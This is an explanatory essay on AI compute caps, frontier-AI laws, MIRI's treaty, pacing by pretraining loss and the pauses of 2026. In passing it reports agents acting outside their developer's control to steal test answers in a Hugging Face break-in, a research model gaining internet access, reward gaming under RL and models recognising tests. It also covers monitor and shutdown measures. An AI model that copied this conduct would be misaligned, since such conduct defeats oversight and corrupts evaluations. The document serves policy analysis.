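A period without disaster is much stronger evidence against the view that disaster was nearly certain than against the view that it was unlikely. If someone starts out thinking that a 1% and a 90% chance of disaster in that period are equally likely to be the right estimate, a period without one would lower the probability that the 90% estimate is right from 50% to about 9%.

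The example favors the reassuring conclusion because it assumes that the danger is the same in every period. People who wanted a cap generally thought the danger would rise as models improved. If they were right, years without serious harm from weak models are very little evidence that later, stronger models will be safe.

Smaller incidents can be more informative than the absence of a large one. To use invented numbers, if something like the Hugging Face break-in had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026 under the 10% view and a 20% chance under the 1% view, the break-in would raise the probability that the 10% view is right from 48% to 73%. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could answer that new software always has security failures and that they expected this one just as much, in which case the break-in wouldn't change that probability. The disagreement is about what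 each side expected, which hardly anyone wrote down beforehand.

### Predictions that can be checked

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 claim that the systems of their time couldn't cause extinction has held up, although people who opposed the cap would have said the same.

They also wrote that many experts thought extreme dangers could plausibly emerge within two to five years, or between October 2025 and October 2028. OpenAI's "Critical" rating falls within that period and supports the prediction for hacking. But the prediction was only that such dangers "could plausibly" emerge, so it wouldn't be refuted if none did by the end of 2028.

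The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom they cite, warned that people could lose control of rogue AI systems in as little as a few years. A small, temporary version of this happened in July 2026, when agents acted outside their developer's control and took some test answers. They didn't try to seize power or ensure their own survival.

Miotti and Wasil's promise that the vast majority of AI innovation could continue unimpeded has held up less well. It may still be true if one counts projects, but the innovations that attracted the most attention in 2026, such as coding agents and new mathematical proofs, came mainly from models that were almost certainly trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

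Sceptics have also made testable claims. In 2026, Marcus wrote that there was no evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was an important step towards broad superintelligence, and suggested that its techniques worked best on things like coding. METR's November results mostly fit this view, because models still did badly at tasks that call for judgement. If later models start to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, that will be good evidence that he was wrong.

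## What became of the limits in law and in later proposals

No government has enacted any of the compute caps proposed in 2023. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds in law used them to decide which developers must test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. They set these thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which are 10 and 100 times the cap Miotti and Wasil wanted.

### What the laws require

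President Biden signed the first of these rules on 30 October 2023, the day before *Taking control* came out. His executive order required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report its safety test results and how they protected it from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the level was 10^23, which covered smaller models in a dangerous field. The Secretary of Commerce could update both numbers.

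President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok 3, the earliest model on Epoch AI's list with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The order's main threshold therefore applied to very little while it was in force, although xAI may have had to report a training run that was under way.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model below 10^25 because of its abilities or its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. These provisions make the EU's rule better suited than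 the American ones to a time when compute is a poor guide to ability.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, came closest to a prohibition. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to get outside audits and have a way to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar damage. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold.

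Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that his main complaint was that it selected models by size rather than risk. The experts he asked for advice largely agreed. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* says they wanted thresholds that the state could update and that combined several factors, such as test results and number of users.

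SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, nonetheless uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A violation can cost these larger developers up to $1 million. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

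New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that New York and Illinois also adopted the 10^26 threshold and that Illinois was the first state to require yearly outside audits.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who can change the level |
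|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Report training, security and test results | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | Audits, ability to shut down, no release if unreasonably risky | State agency, from 2027 |
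| California SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents in 72 hours | Legislature, since the number is in the statute |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California, plus yearly audits | Legislature, since the number is in the statute |

The states chose duties over bans partly because nobody knew enough to write a good ban. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose what they know, but a transparency law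 only produces evidence about the models it covers.

### Revenue and spending tests

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, bases a developer's duties on its finances as well as its compute. An earlier draft relied on revenue alone, so a company with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. Under the July bill, a developer must publish safety information and report incidents from the day it trains past the compute threshold, even if it has no revenue.

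The strictest tier is for companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over the previous three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. About five companies would qualify, and they would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety practices. The Foundation's wording suggests that a company has to meet both tests. If so, the bill closes only part of the loophole, because a company with an enormous budget and no revenue would still avoid the outside assessment.

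The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. Unlike a FLOP count for one training run, this should include experiments, abandoned runs and synthetic data. It is also harder for a company to get under a spending threshold by improving its training methods, since it will probably spend what it saves on compute for one model on more research. But a spending test can identify only companies, so someone still has to find out which of their models are dangerous.

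A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That would help if cheaper chips pushed too many small developers above the thresholds. If better methods let frontier models stay below them, the power to adjust the thresholds would help only if the official could also lower them.

The bill had not had a hearing by mid-September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for one in November. The July version would also have replaced the state laws. Mowshowitz objected in *AI #179 Part 2* that nobody else could enforce the rules if the new federal official chose not to. Trahan's revised version, from December, leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

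### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP exposed a gap in the state laws. In California, a company is a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above 10^26. "Most" implies that Anthropic has done so, so it must publish a safety plan. But the duties to report on new models and on incidents apply only to frontier models, so they may not apply to a Claude model below that level. A company that kept every model below 10^26 would have none of these duties in California, however capable its models were. EU law would still cover any models above 10^25 that it offered in Europe.

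When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Mowshowitz reviewed the company's policy proposals that month in *AI #173* and thought the duties themselves weren't ambitious. McCandlish supports the lower level. In the post that IT之家 reported, he says regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

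McCandlish says the Hugging Face break-in escaped regulation because the rules relied only on 10^26, which overstates the threshold's importance. SB 53 requires a report only if the model is above 10^26 and the incident is serious enough. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that an incident must involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. National Law Review adds theft of a model and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole test answers and hurt nobody, so a threshold of 10^25 would probably not have made the incident reportable, and changing the definition of an incident would have helped more.

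California is now considering that change. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to cases in which a developer loses control of a model. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report's recommendations include requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents, to do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI.

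The California proposal would let officials order a model's immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal won't be binding unless the legislature passes it.

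### The case against 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks 10^25 is too low. In October he attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that used this level, saying in a post that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He argues that safety rules have fixed costs, such as lawyers and audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, so rules that Anthropic helped to write could protect it from competition.

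This point has some merit. Inflection AI was still a start-up when it used about 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2 in 2023. At the optimistic 2024 rental rate, a run that size would cost $7 million. If the price of computation keeps halving every 2.1 years, it will cost about $1 million by 2030, which many start-ups could afford, so "eventually" is a fair description.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. This doesn't fit the evidence well. The largest published estimate is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude many small developers but also some of the best models.

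Lawmakers can avoid most of this conflict by combining a compute threshold of 10^25 with a test of company size, as Anthropic proposes. McCandlish expects the lower level to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A size test would still miss a small company with a dangerous model. The EU's power to add individual models is a reasonable way to handle that case, if the regulator hears about the model in time.

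### The ban that MIRI still wants

Calls to forbid advanced AI have continued, but they no longer always include a compute limit. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, without giving a FLOP figure. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

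The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, still proposes a numerical cap. A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a country would have to submit the training code and a compute estimate to an international agency before the run, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency could refuse permission, ask for copies of the model during training, or order a pause if the model began to look dangerous. The run could go ahead if the agency didn't answer within 30 days, but the agency could extend this period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval.

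The treaty has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Without it, developers could keep improving an existing large model with RL. Judging by its share of the chip-hours, DeepSeek-V3's post-training used roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That stage would have been legal without approval. RL "at pretraining scale", which xAI said it had done for Grok 4, would be far above the cap.

Technical staff at the agency could change these levels. Its executive council could also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

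This is the same 10^24 FLOP limit that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023, but it would now stop work that many companies already do. Every model in the earlier table of those with total compute known from developers' figures is above it. Trinity Large used the least compute, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs less than $1 million at the optimistic rate. Unlike the state laws, which supervise the current way of building general-purpose models, the treaty would end it.

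MIRI accepts this because it expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so the cap has to be well below the frontier to leave a margin for error. More efficient training methods would shrink that margin, by a factor of three to six each year on recent estimates, so the treaty also restricts research into them. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger has good reasons to want all of this, but someone who puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent will think it excessive to give up most of what AI companies now do, especially when tests and audits haven't been tried properly.

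The cap would also be hard to enforce. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month, using only a little more than a megawatt of power. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so hiding one chip in 1,700 would be enough for a secret run.

MIRI's answer is to control the chips as well. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. Eight H100s would take about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so if inspectors could enforce the chip limit, they would hardly need to catch illegal training runs outside the monitored sites. The difficulty is finding the chips that companies and governments already own.

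The draft's notes mention older arms treaties that also relied on numbers. The Washington Naval Treaty listed the ships that its members had to scrap, and a 1991 treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. Rivals can therefore agree on numerical limits, but battleships and missile silos are much easier to count than a month of computation on a thousand chips.

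### Pacing AI by its pretraining loss

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Boston 25 News reports. People in the industry call this "pacing". Pacing requires a measure of how fast AI is developing. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier well enough, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

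In his November post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss as the measure. He expects models to gain new transformative abilities when their loss on OpenAI's test set falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what those abilities will be. By the time companies first use such models, he wants shared rules for testing them and for challenging each developer's argument that its model is safe. He also wants a first limit that no company may cross until it has met a specific safety goal, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

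A big advantage of a loss limit is that better training methods bring a model closer to it, so nobody has to estimate algorithmic progress and lower the limit each year, as they would with a compute cap. Developers can also measure loss during training and stop a run before it crosses the limit.

OpenAI is close to the range Pachocki is worried about. Its best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If OpenAI's best loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate of about 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 around two and a half months after that. At the much slower rate before 2026, it would take nearly a year and a half. If companies want a limit at 0.70, they may have only a few weeks to agree on one.

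Pachocki admits that loss has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different data, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the minimum possible loss. Small improvements near that minimum could matter most, so the last part of the scale might be the most dangerous and the hardest to interpret.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections, which IT之家 summarises. His first is that a limit based only on loss doesn't account for the capability that reinforcement learning adds, so it would stop GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Pachocki had already conceded the general point and proposed using other measurements alongside loss, so they disagree less than it first appears.

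His second objection is that companies would manipulate the measure once it became a limit. They normally want a low loss, but under this rule they would benefit from a high one. A company could, for example, leave text that resembles the test set out of pretraining and add it afterwards. Because the rule would count only the loss from pretraining, the model would look weaker than it was.

Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more RL, and that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score by any means. This is probably his best objection, because the limit could then make models less safe. He has some evidence from Anthropic's automated tests, in which models with larger pretraining runs behaved better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where a lower score means fewer signs of misalignment. But he warns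 that larger models also recognise tests more often, which could explain at least part of the improvement.

### Kaplan's alternatives and limits on total compute

Kaplan would use several measures instead of one limit. Companies would track the ability of finished models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up their research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait some time before using a new frontier model internally to build the next one.

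This would be much harder to game than a single number, but Kaplan doesn't say which result would require a company to stop. Pachocki's proposal is cruder but has a clearer stopping point. An agreement could combine the two, with an ability score as the main limit and loss as an early warning, since loss can be measured before post-training begins.

Another option is to limit all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three members of Congress in December 2026, would make this possible. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let a federal testing centre require companies to stay within bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, the most obvious of which is compute. They also think the centre could use it to ban fully automated AI research, but most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for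 18 months.

A limit on total compute would cover experiments, RL, synthetic data and any number of runs just below 10^26. Unlike a limit on single runs, it would also slow the search for better methods, and outsiders could check it more easily.

The hard part would be deciding what counts as capabilities work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave 6% of its research and development compute to safety in one week of July 2026. If the company relabelled a tenth of the rest as safety work, the safety share would rise to about 15% without any change in the work. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, is both safety and capabilities work. It might be better to limit all research compute and let companies divide it as they like, though safety research would then compete with capabilities research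 for a smaller total.

Anthropic has started to publish other measures of pace. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took part in more than 90% of it. Anthropic also monitored over 30,000 agents working at the same time. Its live monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' more than one billion decisions, which amounts to over 20,000 blocked actions. These figures could eventually support a limit on how much research AI may lead, if outside auditors could check them.

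### The pauses of 2026

Some companies stopped work in 2026, though for much less than the six months the 2023 open letter asked for. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning while it rewrote its safety rules, according to Axios's "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules" (August 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping all training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explained in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company has since cut off live internet access for frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

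On 30 November, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a short version of the delay Kaplan recommends.

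Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that in June the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Both were still offline a week later. The order concerned what Fable would help people do, not training compute.

Even combined, the three company pauses total less than ten weeks. The open letter also called for all the labs to stop together, in a way that outsiders could verify. In 2026, each company stopped for its own reasons while its competitors kept going.

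However, models now improve more in six weeks than they did in 2023. The length of tasks they can complete doubled about every six months after GPT-4 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. A complete six-month halt in 2023 would have meant losing roughly one doubling, while a complete six-week halt now would mean losing almost 40% of one.

But smaller-scale research continues during Anthropic's delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.
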